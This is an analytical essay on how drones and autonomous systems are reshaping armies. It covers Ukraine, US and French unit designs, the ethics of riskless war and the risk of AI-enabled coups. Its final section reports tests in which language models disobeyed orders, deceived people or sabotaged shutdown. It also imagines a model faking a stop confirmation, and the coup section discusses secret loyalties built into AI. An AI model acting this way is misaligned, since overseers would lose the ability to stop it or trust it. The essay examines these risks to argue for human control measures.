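Rubicon's expansion made it harder to maintain quality. By spring 2026, at least seven in ten of its members had joined within about a year. If the specialists who left with its former commander all came from the original group, newcomers made up about five in six. Lee and Putiata say the growth also strained support for its front-line detachments. A large centre with known bases is also a good target, and Sokolov argues that Ukraine exploits this.

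Sokolov concludes that Russia can mobilise resources quickly but struggles to keep innovating, whereas Ukraine's looser network adapts better. This contrast is too simple, because Ukraine also has a centralised branch and Russia has moved beyond a single centre. In April 2026 military-linked media said that more than 30 units of Russia's new Unmanned Systems Forces were already fighting, and one of these units later said that its operators coordinated closely with Rubicon. Several of the units had opened their social media channels only days before the announcement, so the announcement was partly publicity. Still, Russia now seems to have a drone branch with an elite core, as Ukraine does.

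### New American commands

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star general. Ryan (2026) writes in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* that it is due by 1 October 2027, but that the Pentagon first has to work with Congress on the necessary legislation. The command would have its own personnel, budget, purchasing authority and career paths, and would support the regional commands that run American operations. Until then, the Pentagon's office for unmanned systems is preparing for the command's launch.

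A day after the speech, Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle ordered the Army to set up its own Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, or FASCOM. His memo did not name a leader, location or date, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). It told planners to work out quickly how autonomous systems fit into at least six kinds of existing unit: aviation, armour, artillery and missiles, supply, engineering and training. It also asked the Army to prioritise buying autonomous weapons, combat vehicles, supply boats and mine-clearing machines, and to field them by fiscal year 2028.

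On 13 October General Christopher LaNeve, the acting chief of staff, announced that the Futures and Concepts Command, a headquarters officially active only since February, would become the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (FASCOM). Defense Daily's *LaNeve Redesignates Army’s FCC To Be New Futures and Autonomous Systems Command* reports that it will have a three-star general and take over the work of five organisations, including the Army's medical research command. So for now, FASCOM is mostly a merger of research and testing bodies.

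The tests take place in the Army's corps, its largest fighting formations. MeriTalk's *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing* (2026) describes the plans. I Corps will test an autonomous artillery or missile battery and a company of autonomous boats, and III Corps will test an armoured reconnaissance company. V Corps will test a company that breaches obstacles, and XVIII Airborne Corps will test drone companies for reconnaissance and transport. In the Eighth Army, attack helicopter pilots will directly control drones' sensors to aim at targets beyond the horizon. Military Times reports that an assessment of the breaching unit is due in early 2027.

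The human-machine platoon is an older and much smaller project. It dates from 2023, when Christine Wormuth, then Army secretary, set the goal of "no blood for first contact", according to *The Right Way to Get to Human-Machine Integration* (Dooley and Miles, 2025). The Army planned its first platoon for fiscal year 2027, which ends in September 2027. Shephard Media reports that there will be versions for armoured and infantry units.

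Young and Winstead's description of an experimental platoon of 18 soldiers is the best guide to how infantry are reorganising around machines. One of the platoon's vehicles is the S-MET, a small carrier that the Army bought to carry infantry soldiers' loads. Engineers added a self-driving kit and other equipment so that it could do more. A modified version called ORIGIN can mount a heavy machine gun or grenade launcher together with an anti-tank missile, a camera on a mast, a smoke generator, or a tethered observation drone. The platoon can therefore send a machine to look, to hide the soldiers' movement behind smoke, or to shoot. ORIGIN was still experimental, so the finished platoon may use other vehicles.

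### France and Britain

France's Pendragon is closer to a robot unit in the full sense. The Ministère des Armées describes it in a press note, *Déplacement de Catherine Vautrin, ministre des Armées et des Anciens combattants* (2026), as the French army's first autonomous robotic unit, eventually with 75 drones and ground robots that cooperate to reach a military objective. The ministry's agency for defence AI leads the project. At a demonstration in June 2026, journalists were to see automatic identification and firing, and a chase after a flying drone, inside a netted flight hall.

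Work on the unit began in March 2025, and it should enter service in summer 2027. According to RTVI's *Роботы вместо пехоты*, which retells a Le Point article, a lieutenant colonel in charge of the unit's tactics said it would take over some of an infantry company's tasks. About 15 people would direct the machines from the rear, instead of 120 to 130 soldiers being put at risk. That is about five machines per person. The 15 seem to include only the people controlling the machines. The ground robots weigh two to three tonnes and run on combustion engines, so somebody will also have to refuel and repair them.

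According to the officer, the main difference from Ukraine is who coordinates the machines. Ukrainians mostly steer each one individually, while in Pendragon an officer gives instructions and software called C2 Pendragon distributes the work among them. Boursorama's *Programme Pendragon* (2026) quotes the army calling the project "le coup d'après", the next move after Ukraine. However, Ukraine's methods have survived jamming and artillery, while Pendragon has so far been tested on a training ground in Brittany.

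The rest of the French army is learning from experiments in its local units. For more than a year it has run 18 local experimental units under its laboratory for future combat, according to *L'armée de Terre mise sur 18 laboratoires locaux* (Boero, 2026). According to *« Je vois tout »* (Boero, 2026), the 152nd Infantry Regiment received its first drone in 2019, now builds its own, and tested its drone section at the Mourmelon camp in June. General Jacques de Montgros, who became army chief in the summer, says the army will have 14,000 drones at the end of 2026, up from 4,000 at the start of the year. "On tâtonne un peu" ("we are feeling our way a bit"), he told AFP in Boursorama's *On tatonne* (2026). He does not want to lock the army into fixed structures while the technology changes this fast.

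Britain's Strategic Defence Review, which the Ministry of Defence published in June 2025, proposed a "20-40-40" mix for the army. Crewed vehicles and aircraft make up 20 per cent and control the rest, 40 per cent are reusable machines such as drones that survive several missions, and 40 per cent are shells, missiles and drones that the army uses once. The people in the second row would then often sit in armoured vehicles, much closer to the enemy than Pendragon's 15 soldiers in the rear. *Ares & Athena*, the British Army's research journal, is more cautious. It accepts that remote and autonomous systems may help to create the necessary numbers, but warns against "the siren call of automation" and expects infantry somewhere to be digging trenches long into this century.

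### From one machine to a formation

Retired US Army leaders Rowland and Hester describe four steps, from operating single machines to commanding autonomous formations. Each step requires different people to learn something new.

As long as one soldier steers one robot, most of the change falls on sergeants. An operator staring at a screen cannot watch the ground around them, so the sergeant has to choose a hiding place, post a guard, and make sure there are charged batteries and a spare antenna. A captain can treat the robot much like any other weapon. Most of Ukraine's ground robots are at this stage.

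When each soldier supervises several robots, the sergeant has to manage the soldiers' attention too. Two robots may need help at once, and someone has to decide which one must wait or be abandoned. The sergeant also has to notice when a soldier is overloaded, because laboratory experiments suggest that operators often don't notice it themselves. The officer faces the harder question of which machines may fire while nobody is watching their camera feeds.

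In mixed teams the burden shifts towards lieutenants and captains. Rowland and Hester imagine some machines going ahead to find enemy positions, obstacles and usable routes, while others jam, deceive or bring supplies. An officer then has to time the advance so that the infantry arrives after the robots have opened a route but before the enemy closes it, and has to plan what each part of the team does if the radio fails. Robots, like infantrymen, also need limits such as not firing across the boundary with the next unit, as the consultancy Nous Group points out in *Military Command and Control evolution in an age of human-machine teaming*. The Army Research Laboratory, in a study of autonomous reconnaissance that Military Times describes, named trust, communications, shared understanding and mental load as areas that still need research.

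Commanding an autonomous formation means giving it a goal and letting it work out how to reach it. Rowland and Hester want officers to do this through mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them choose how. The idea comes from the Prussian army, where it was later named Auftragstaktik. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process And Mission Command* argues for a strict reading, in which the commander sets only the intent and subordinates decide everything else as freely as possible.

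Orders to a robot are likely to be longer than orders to a person, although mission command is supposed to make orders shorter. Suppose a captain orders a lieutenant to take a bridge so that supplies can cross by evening. If the bridge has already collapsed, a good lieutenant looks for a ford, because the order included the reason. Software may be able to do the same if its designers foresaw that case, but otherwise it will keep attacking a useless bridge. The officer therefore has to write down far more for a machine, including the area, the kinds of target, the time limit and the conditions for stopping. The Cipher Brief's *autonomy on the battlefield* gives examples of the authority a machine could be given, from searching a defined area for the enemy to destroying targets in an area without civilians, and stresses that the commander remains responsible for all of it.

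Pendragon aims at this last step. It would leave the French officer in charge of a formation whose behaviour depends on software, so the officer would need to know the software's weaknesses as well as a captain knows a lieutenant's. People usually learn such weaknesses by doing the work themselves. The colonels who will command the first autonomous units started their careers without robots, and later officers may start with machines that already run by themselves. Both groups could miss out on years of steering single robots and learning where they get stuck.

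Rowland and Hester want brigades to start using large numbers of machines at their home bases before the technology is perfect, so that they find the failures before they go to the Army's big training centres. Rowland has already written about one brigade's trial of autonomous supply vehicles in *Autonomous Ground Vehicles and the Sustainment Problem* (Dibernardo and Rowland, 2026). The advice is sound, though it would mean breaking a lot of robots in peacetime. Montgros likewise says the army must not hesitate to break his drones.

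### A shorter chain of approval

Machines also change the chain of command because they carry cameras. If an infantry squad sees a Russian group in a wood, its request for a strike passes through company, battalion and brigade, and the answer comes back the same way. At two minutes per headquarters in each direction, this takes 12 minutes, and by then the group has probably moved.

Officers of the Third Army Corps say their battle captains no longer wait for approval to travel up and down the hierarchy, Bidochko reports. A battle captain, the officer who runs a headquarters' operations during a shift, sees the same live picture as the units and coordinates them directly. Junior officers decide how to carry out their commander's intent, and there is less paperwork. The corps reorganised its command before Operation Vivaldi, according to Ryan, though it is hard to say how much that contributed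 to the result. The officers are describing their own corps, and nobody has published how long approvals took before and after the change.

The American equivalent is called Next Generation Command and Control. In *The Army's Command-and-Control Reboot*, McFarlane, Ellis and Evans (2026) present it as a revolution in how the Army makes decisions and passes on orders. McFarlane and Ellis are generals who helped design it, so their enthusiasm is unsurprising. There is good reason to make headquarters smaller as well as faster. Defense One (2025) argues that staffs have grown over time and that their sprawling command posts are easy targets, as Ukraine's destruction of Russian headquarters shows. It reports that military planners want software agents, programs that pursue a goal by themselves, to take over some of the work of combining information.

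### Generals who steer squads

A shared view of the battlefield lets junior officers act without asking their superiors, but it also lets senior commanders bypass them. The U.S. Army's *Tactical Reconnaissance Strike in Ukraine* describes a Russian armoured attack on Ukrainian tanks and infantry vehicles that could not yet see it from two kilometres away. The brigade commander, far behind the line, watched the attack on a tablet through his drones and began directing the defence himself, using his reconnaissance company and forward anti-tank teams. He was right to do so in this case, because he knew more than the soldiers who were about to fight.

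The habit is dangerous in other cases. The American writer Peter W. Singer warned in 2009 of "tactical generals". One four-star general proudly told him that he had spent two hours watching drone footage of a compound, then ordered the strike himself and chose the size of the bomb. Somebody else could have chosen the bomb, but nobody else could do the general's own work during those two hours. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, a Ukrainian brigade holds 15 to 30 kilometres of front, so a commander absorbed in one trench loses sight of nearly all of it.

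The screen also leaves things out. A drone does not show that a squad has run out of water, that its leader is in shock, or that there are voices in the next cellar. Colonel Ethan Diven, who commanded an American armoured brigade, told British officers in March 2026 that he used to go where the action was and talk to the sergeant in the fight, to check what he heard on the radio and saw on the digital map. He now thinks this is probably no longer the best decision, according to DVIDS's *U.S. and U.K Army leaders discuss armored warfare* (2026). He recommends simple, clear orders that hold up under continuous contact with the enemy. But commanders who stay back have only the screen, so they are more tempted to steer the squad from it even though they know less about the squad's condition.

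In *Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission Command Principles*, Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern (2026) examined the American armed forces between 1989 and 1993, when an earlier wave of technology arrived. They scored selected doctrines, technologies and operations as minus one, zero or plus one, according to whether each hindered or helped mission command on paper and in practice, and added up the scores over time. They found that technology both helped and hindered it. They read the Army's revised field manual of 1993 as an institutional correction that strengthened mission command after the experiences of those years. The scores depend on the three researchers' judgement and the period is short, but reports from Ukraine also suggest that the same equipment can loosen or tighten control, depending partly on the army's rules.

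An army can make rules of this kind deliberately. It could let a general watch any squad's video but send orders only to the next level down, and record every exception. Such a rule will be harder to keep among allies. Montgros says that in late October 2026 France connected its targeting system, Arcadia, with Maven, the American system that NATO uses. The connection helps allied armies fight together, but it may also lead more headquarters, from more countries, to try to influence decisions about a single trench.

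### New trades

If infantry survives as a small elite, as Biletskyi expects, the mix of people around it will change. Lava's attack near Kupiansk sent no soldiers onto the battlefield, but the Khartiia corps pointed out afterwards that dozens of its people had worked on it, including planners, engineers, mechanics and communications specialists. At NC13, Reuters met a 44-year-old mechanic with the call sign Chimera and a 23-year-old deputy commander, Bar, who used to be a bartender.

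Supply work grows as well. Xen and Creedican propose drone battalions that could operate 50 to 100 machines at once, with thousands more machines and spare parts in stock. They say even drones meant for repeated use rarely survive more than several missions. If 100 machines fly two missions a day and last five missions each, the battalion loses 40 a day, or about 1,200 a month, and people have to order, store, test and deliver the replacements.

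The US Army has two specialist jobs for drones and robotics. The 15X is an enlisted soldier who works with small drones, and the 390A is a robotics technician with the rank of warrant officer, a technical expert between the sergeants and the commissioned officers. The first 390A technicians became active in October 2026. In the memo, Telle asks for such posts in all units that need them, and ExecutiveGov's *Army to Establish Futures & Autonomous Systems Command* reports that the Army will change the official lists of posts for units that use autonomous systems. If a company has no post for a drone pilot, it usually has to use one of its riflemen, so its infantry shrinks without anyone having decided that it should.

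Learning to steer the machines takes days or weeks, as the Ukrainian and American trials suggest, but keeping up with changes in the technology is harder. "The truth of six months ago is not necessarily the truth of today", Montgros told AFP, and he counts the skills to recruit for, the training and the doctrine among his open questions. Soldiers who know only one model of drone will have outdated skills before their first promotion. France's regiments may have found a partial answer by building drones themselves, since people who can build one can usually adapt the next. The army is also buying a small factory, possibly in containers, where regiments could produce the drones they need. It costs two million euros and should make several tens of thousands of drones.

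Promotion is a longer-term problem. An army that promotes its best drone pilot to sergeant loses that pilot to leadership duties, whereas a warrant officer can rise in rank and keep doing technical work. That solves the problem for experts but not for future commanders. An officer who spends six years working with drones in an infantry battalion is evaluated by infantry officers, who may see those years as time away from the real job. Hegseth has told the services to develop career fields for autonomous warfare, and a separate command could allow a drone officer to become a general. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, imagine an infantry company in 2028 whose platoons all consist of mixed squads of soldiers and autonomous vehicles. The captain of that company would need to understand both infantry and autonomous vehicles, which is a reason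 to move officers between the two fields instead of separating them permanently.

### In every unit or in a branch of their own?

Armies disagree most about who should own the machines. In 2026 the US Army closed the Unmanned Assault Battalion of its 173rd Airborne Brigade in Europe, less than a year after setting it up. The battalion of about 600 was meant to test how such a unit could fight. Military Times' *LaNeve to industry* (2026) reports that members of Congress from both parties sent a letter protesting the closure and asking how the Army would keep learning drone warfare from Ukraine. The Wall Street Journal linked the closure to LaNeve's "back-to-basics" approach.

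Major General Christopher Norrie, the acting commander of US Army forces in Europe and Africa, defended the Army's decentralised approach. He said Ukraine and Russia have built whole drone brigades and forces, whereas the US Army wants to "accelerate learning across all units" and soon put attack drones in every squad. The argument has merit because a squad that needs a drone now cannot wait for another unit to agree, and a sergeant who never trains with robots will use them badly in the first week of a war.

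The case for a separate organisation rests on speed and protection. Ryan argues that a single command can make better use of new technology on land, at sea and in the air, and work more closely with industry. It can also buy equipment for everyone, which might have prevented the US Army from ending up with robots that cannot communicate with each other. Because it has its own budget, a commander who prefers tanks cannot cut drones first. The battalion in Europe had no such protection and lasted less than a year.

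Drones seem to be following a path similar to that of machine guns in the British army, with simple ones in the squads and ones that are harder to operate in specialist units. In 1915 the British moved the heavy machine guns from their infantry battalions to a new Machine Gun Corps, whose crews could specialise and combine their fire. The battalions got lighter Lewis guns instead, and these spread among ordinary soldiers while the corps existed. The separate corps was useful while the skill was rare. In 1922 the army disbanded it and returned the heavy guns to the infantry.

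The evidence from Ukraine is weaker than both sides suggest, because the units being compared differ in much more than structure. Rubicon started with selected crews and plenty of money, and some of its success came at the expense of the ordinary units that lost those crews. The 3rd Assault Brigade, the showcase for robots inside a brigade, is also unusually well organised and popular with volunteers. To test the effect of structure, an army would have to give two similar brigades equivalent machines and people, put the robots in a separate battalion in one and spread them across the companies in the other, and have both fight the same opponent. The battalion in Europe could have provided one side of that comparison.

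Still, the nature of the work suggests which units should do it. Every brigade needs supply robots daily, on roads that only its own soldiers know well, so the robots belong in the brigade. Long-range strikes and the hunt for enemy drone crews require rare skills and expensive equipment, and a brigade may not need them every day, so it makes sense to concentrate them. Ukraine has roughly this arrangement, but it makes the branch and the brigades compete for the same recruits.

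The United States may arrive at something similar without planning to. The Army wants robots throughout its formations, while the Pentagon wants a powerful command with its own people and money. An infantry battalion and the Autonomous Warfare Command could then both want the same drone specialist finishing training in late 2027, and whichever offers the better career is likely to get the better pilots.

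## What is lost when fewer soldiers are needed to fight?

A government that can fight with a few people at screens puts far fewer of its own citizens at risk. Bradley Strawser, an American philosopher and former Air Force officer, argued in his 2010 essay "Moral Predators" that governments have a duty to reduce the risk to their soldiers in this way when they can. He starts from the modest principle that commanders who order soldiers to do something worthwhile must not expose them to a deadly risk that does nothing to help achieve it. On this view, it is wrong to send a crewed aircraft if a drone can do the job as well.

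The principle that soldiers should not take unnecessary risks is hard to reject for the work that ground robots mostly do in Ukraine. When a soldier dies carrying water to a trench that a robot could have reached, the risk served no purpose. Some people find it dishonourable to kill from safety. Jenkins (2014), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, cites Strawser's answer that armies have long tried to move their fighters further from the enemy, and sees drones as no different in this respect from weapons that people already accept.

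Strawser says the duty applies only if the safer method works as well as the dangerous one, is not unjust and does not make the world worse. Innovation Toronto quotes him as saying that one has to start by asking "is the cause just?" Fighting an unjust war safely does not give an army the right to fight it. The blog post *Moral Predators*, which borrows his title, uses these conditions against him, objecting that strikes without judicial oversight are unjust whatever else they achieve.

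In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), the Yale law professor Paul Kahn considers why soldiers may kill enemy soldiers who have personally done nothing wrong. He thinks they may do so because each side endangers the other. If one side risks nothing, its enemies no longer threaten it, and the usual justification for killing them weakens even if its cause is just. Kahn argues that such a war has to become policing, with different institutions to decide on force and different rules for using it, since police may not shoot people just for wearing the enemy's uniform.

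Kahn's premise is open to doubt. Artillery crews have long killed infantrymen who could not shoot back, and a country resisting an invasion hardly owes the invaders a fair chance to kill its soldiers. His worry fits some wars much better than others. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 without losing anyone in combat, whereas in Ukraine both armies hunt each other's drone crews, so the risk is unequal but mutual. If a rich country sent robots against an enemy that could not reach their operators, Kahn's worry would apply, and that enemy would have more reason to attack civilians, whom it could reach.

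Protecting soldiers can also put civilians on the other side at greater risk. The just-war theorist Michael Walzer judges how serious a people is about just war partly by the risk its soldiers accept to protect civilians. *The Drone Wars and Just War*, from ELCA, an American Lutheran church, cites this standard and describes signs that armies using drones put their own protection ahead of telling fighters from civilians. Robots could make Walzer's standard easier to meet if the army is willing to lose them.

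### Do safer soldiers make wars easier to start?

Strawser's principle compares two ways of carrying out a mission already chosen, but having a safe way may also affect the choice. In a guest post for The American Prospect, James Igoe Walsh, a political scientist at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, quotes P. W. Singer's worry that uncrewed systems let politicians avoid the political consequences of sending condolence letters.

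Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, tested whether using drones makes the public more willing to support an attack. They recruited over 3,000 Americans online and gave each a fictional conflict in which the United States would attack with drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops. The attack had one of four aims, such as fighting terrorists or protecting an allied government from an internal threat. For all four aims, people were more likely to support the attack when it used drones. But the increase was small, about as large as the difference in support between men and women, and the researchers thought it would rarely change which side had a majority.

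Even that effect may come from what people infer when a government chooses drones, such as that the mission is especially dangerous for troops. In three further experiments, McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, therefore told participants that the weather had determined the choice between drones and ground troops. Support for using force was then the same for both.

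The 2015 result is weak evidence that wars become easier to start, and the 2020 result suggests no effect on public opinion. Neither settles how leaders behave, because the participants all reacted to an attack already proposed, and Singer worries mainly about which attacks politicians propose. The surveys also measure opinion before a war, but the condolence letters that turn voters against it arrive later.

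*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) studied decisions made after a crisis has begun. Twenty-eight people with military experience formed seven teams, each playing a planning staff. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional country shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. Four teams learned that it was a Predator drone, and three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died.

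All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If three of the seven teams were going to recommend a strike whichever aircraft they lost, chance would put all three in the crewed group only once in 35 times. An officer on a team that had lost a drone joked, "Where do you bury the survivors?", and his team agreed that it was not going to war over a Predator. Two of the teams that had lost a crew sent troops across the border to recover the bodies.

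Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers about a similar case. They too preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued. Real crises have followed the same pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria.

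These results suggest less escalation, but they cover only how a country reacts to losing its own drone. A drone that kills people may provoke the country it hits as much as a piloted aircraft would. In another of Lin-Greenberg's games, players were more willing to shoot at a rival's drones, presumably because they expected little retaliation. According to MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, his 2025 book finds that drones lead leaders to use force in a wider range of situations, but that the clashes often stay contained. Wars could still become more common. For example, if drones tripled the number of clashes and halved the chance that each one grew into a war, the expected number of wars would rise by half.

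Mike LeBlanc, a former Marine whose company makes humanoid robots, expects robot armies to cancel each other out, much as nuclear weapons do. In *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), a TIME story reprinted in The Independent (Uganda), he says that "droid battles" would turn war into an economic conflict. He concedes that once people leave the battlefield, what would remain is attacks on the enemy's morale, such as the Russian strikes that cut off heating in Ukraine. He thinks such attacks are better than firebombing people.

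LeBlanc sells the robots, and his forecast doesn't explain why a country that has lost its machines would give in. In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke asks whether countries will be able to fight without human casualties or whether war will continue to require human sacrifice. So far, the evidence from Ukraine, where forces hunt drone crews, favours the second answer.

### Soldiers as a check on their own government

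Governments also need soldiers at home, or at least need them not to change sides. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even a dictator needs people to staff the police and the army. If he antagonises them too much, or mistreats the population they come from, they might overthrow him or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers can also refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both restraints, and better surveillance makes it easier to stop protests before they grow.

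Kulveit and colleagues think that states became more responsive to their citizens partly because they needed educated workers, taxpayers and motivated troops. They compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the military. If AI systems did most of the work and fighting and generated most of the tax revenue, governments would have less reason to listen to their citizens, even without a coup.

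The military part of this claim is weak by itself. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and France did so around the turn of the century, and both governments still answer to voters. A small army does not lead to dictatorship while the state still needs people for everything else. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of the idea, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Losing soldiers as a check on the government would matter most in countries where elections and courts are already weak and the army's reluctance to shoot is one of the few restraints left.

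Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a faster route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who seizes power needs many people to help, including soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to keep the state running.
2. Sufficiently capable AI systems could do this work instead.
3. A few people could control those systems. A head of state could demand machines loyal to himself, a developer could build in a secret loyalty, or a small group could keep the most capable systems for its own use.
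4. Those few people could then seize power even if almost everyone else would have refused to help.

Davidson and colleagues add that the machines would not have to defeat the rest of the army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions because other units did not want to fight their own countrymen.

Current machines could not occupy a parliament on their own. Ukraine's ground robots probably take several thousand people to run, and most of them cannot climb stairs. But even if machines still need some people, it matters how many, because each person might refuse an illegal order. France's Pendragon unit would use about 15 operators instead of up to 130 soldiers. Suppose that each person would refuse an illegal order with a probability of 5 per cent, independently of the others. The chance of at least one refusal would be 99.9 per cent among 130 soldiers and 54 per cent among 15 operators.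 Someone plotting a coup could make the chance much lower by picking the 15 operators.

Mechanics could refuse too, though perhaps too late. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Martial law lasted about six hours. An armed robot in a Ukrainian trench runs for about a day before its battery gives out, so if Yoon had sent similar robots, mechanics who refused to recharge them could not have affected the outcome unless they had noticed the preparations and warned somebody.

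### When troops refuse and when they obey

Soldiers helped to stop South Korean President Yoon's martial law decree. Lawmakers got into the National Assembly and voted it down, and the Constitutional Court later credited both the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament for the leaders of the August 1991 coup, which collapsed within three days.

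Armies sometimes obey orders to attack protesters, and a single refusal often changes nothing. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army against the protesters in Beijing, but another officer took over, and the 38th was among the units that shot their way into the city. Myanmar's army followed its commander into a coup in 2021 and killed hundreds of protesters within two months. Rulers who expect refusals can look for more obedient troops, and machines would make that search easier.

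Soldiers' independence is also dangerous. The Chilean officers who overthrew Salvador Allende, the elected president, in 1973 were disobeying their government. Machines that only the lawful authorities could command would have been harder to turn against him. Fewer soldiers could therefore mean fewer military coups, provided that somebody reliably keeps the machines under lawful control instead of one person's control.

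Moving people to a second row probably makes even those who stay less likely to refuse orders. The soldiers in Seoul met their fellow citizens in the doorways, whereas an operator elsewhere would have seen them on a screen. In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, an instructor told volunteers to give another person electric shocks, which were fake. When the victim was in another room, 26 of 40 volunteers went up to the maximum, compared with 12 of 40 when they had to press the victim's hand onto a shock plate. The comparison with drone operators is only suggestive, because later researchers have doubted how many volunteers believed the shocks were real, and drone cameras can show a face clearly.

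Davidson and colleagues propose that military AI follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, that armies buy from several suppliers, and that no small group be able to direct enough machines to seize power. They also want independent experts to check the systems for secret loyalties.

That check is the hardest to carry out. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recall in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that inspectors under the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles could tell a banned SS-20 from an outwardly identical SS-25 by measuring neutrons. They know of no comparable measurement for AI. Researchers can examine the inside of a neural network, but their methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

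An army could split control of armed robots among people without any new science. It could put the robots' ammunition under a different commander from the operators and require people from both units to release it, just as launching a nuclear missile takes two officers. Requiring a person to approve every shot gives little protection if one colonel chooses all the approvers. Suppliers could also obstruct a coup, but the American memorandum of June 2026 prohibits any supplier from being able to disable a system that troops depend on. This rule would protect an army acting unlawfully from a company's veto just as it protects a lawful one.

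### One fault in every machine

Robots that run the same software can all fail at once. If each of a hundred robots has an independent 1 per cent chance of breaking down on a given day, the army loses about one a day and can plan for it. If a shared fault has a 1 per cent chance each day of stopping them all, the average loss is the same, but when the fault occurs nothing is guarding the position.

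There is good evidence that the networks machines rely on suffer such failures. As Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The attack also cut remote access to about 5,800 German wind turbines, apparently unintentionally. On 24 July 2025 a fault in Starlink's software interrupted the service worldwide for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, reported that it was down along the entire front. There is no publicly known case of an intruder turning a whole fleet of armed robots on its owners, which would be harder than switching it off.

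A person in the second row can respond to an outage if the army has prepared for one. Ukrainian crews already fit several kinds of communication link to one robot. An army can install new software on a tenth of its machines first and keep an older version ready for the rest, though this delays the fix for a fault that the enemy is already exploiting. Some operators also have to stay within reach of the machines and stay in practice at steering them by hand. Each of these precautions takes people or time that automation was supposed to save.

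### Machines that react to each other

On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then mostly recovered. Trading programs had been selling to one another faster than people could follow. The recovery began after an exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in one important contract for five seconds. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, fears a similar "flash war" between opposing weapons, each treating the other's response as a new attack.

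Nobody has seen the speed of autonomous systems cause unintended escalation in a real conflict. It did so in a war game described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Wong and colleagues for the RAND Corporation, but that was one game. Simulations with language models add some evidence. Fujimoto and Benz summarise a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, in which five models played national decision-makers who could negotiate, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated early, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common, but in rare cases most of the models took violent or nuclear ones.

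These models chose from a menu in a text simulation, and they are several generations old. No army has said it lets a language model decide on nuclear strikes. The results are a reason to keep such models away from decisions about retaliation, but they are weak evidence about interceptors, which follow narrower rules and shoot at drones.

When an exchange of fire takes seconds, a person watching a screen cannot stop it shot by shot. In Lin-Greenberg's wargames, a player asked whether to "escalate to deter", and a colleague talked him out of it. Such a conversation takes minutes, which a person can secure in advance by limiting how many shots a system may fire before it pauses and by forbidding it to fire across a border. A mass attack may continue during the pause, so pausing suits a tense border in peacetime better than the air defence of Kyiv.

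### Machines that act against their commanders

The evidence that AI systems may disobey comes from tests rather than battle. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that put 12 language models through simulated crises. Some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders or deceived people without being told to, and models with better reasoning were no safer. The same year, Palisade Research told several models to work through a list of tasks and to allow a shutdown if one came. OpenAI's o3 still sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs.

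Most software on today's drones could not do anything similar, because a program that, for example, keeps a lorry in the middle of the picture has no plan that a shutdown would interrupt. The danger grows if armies give control of whole formations to general-purpose models, which can make plans and might treat an order to stop as an obstacle. If such a model also controlled the operator's screen, it could display a false confirmation when the operator pressed the stop button.

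An operator therefore needs a way to stop the machines that does not depend on their software, such as a separate radio receiver that cuts power to the weapon. Ground crews can also stop them, more slowly, by not recharging or reloading them. Neither method works after take-off on an attack drone without a modem, like the Russian V2U.
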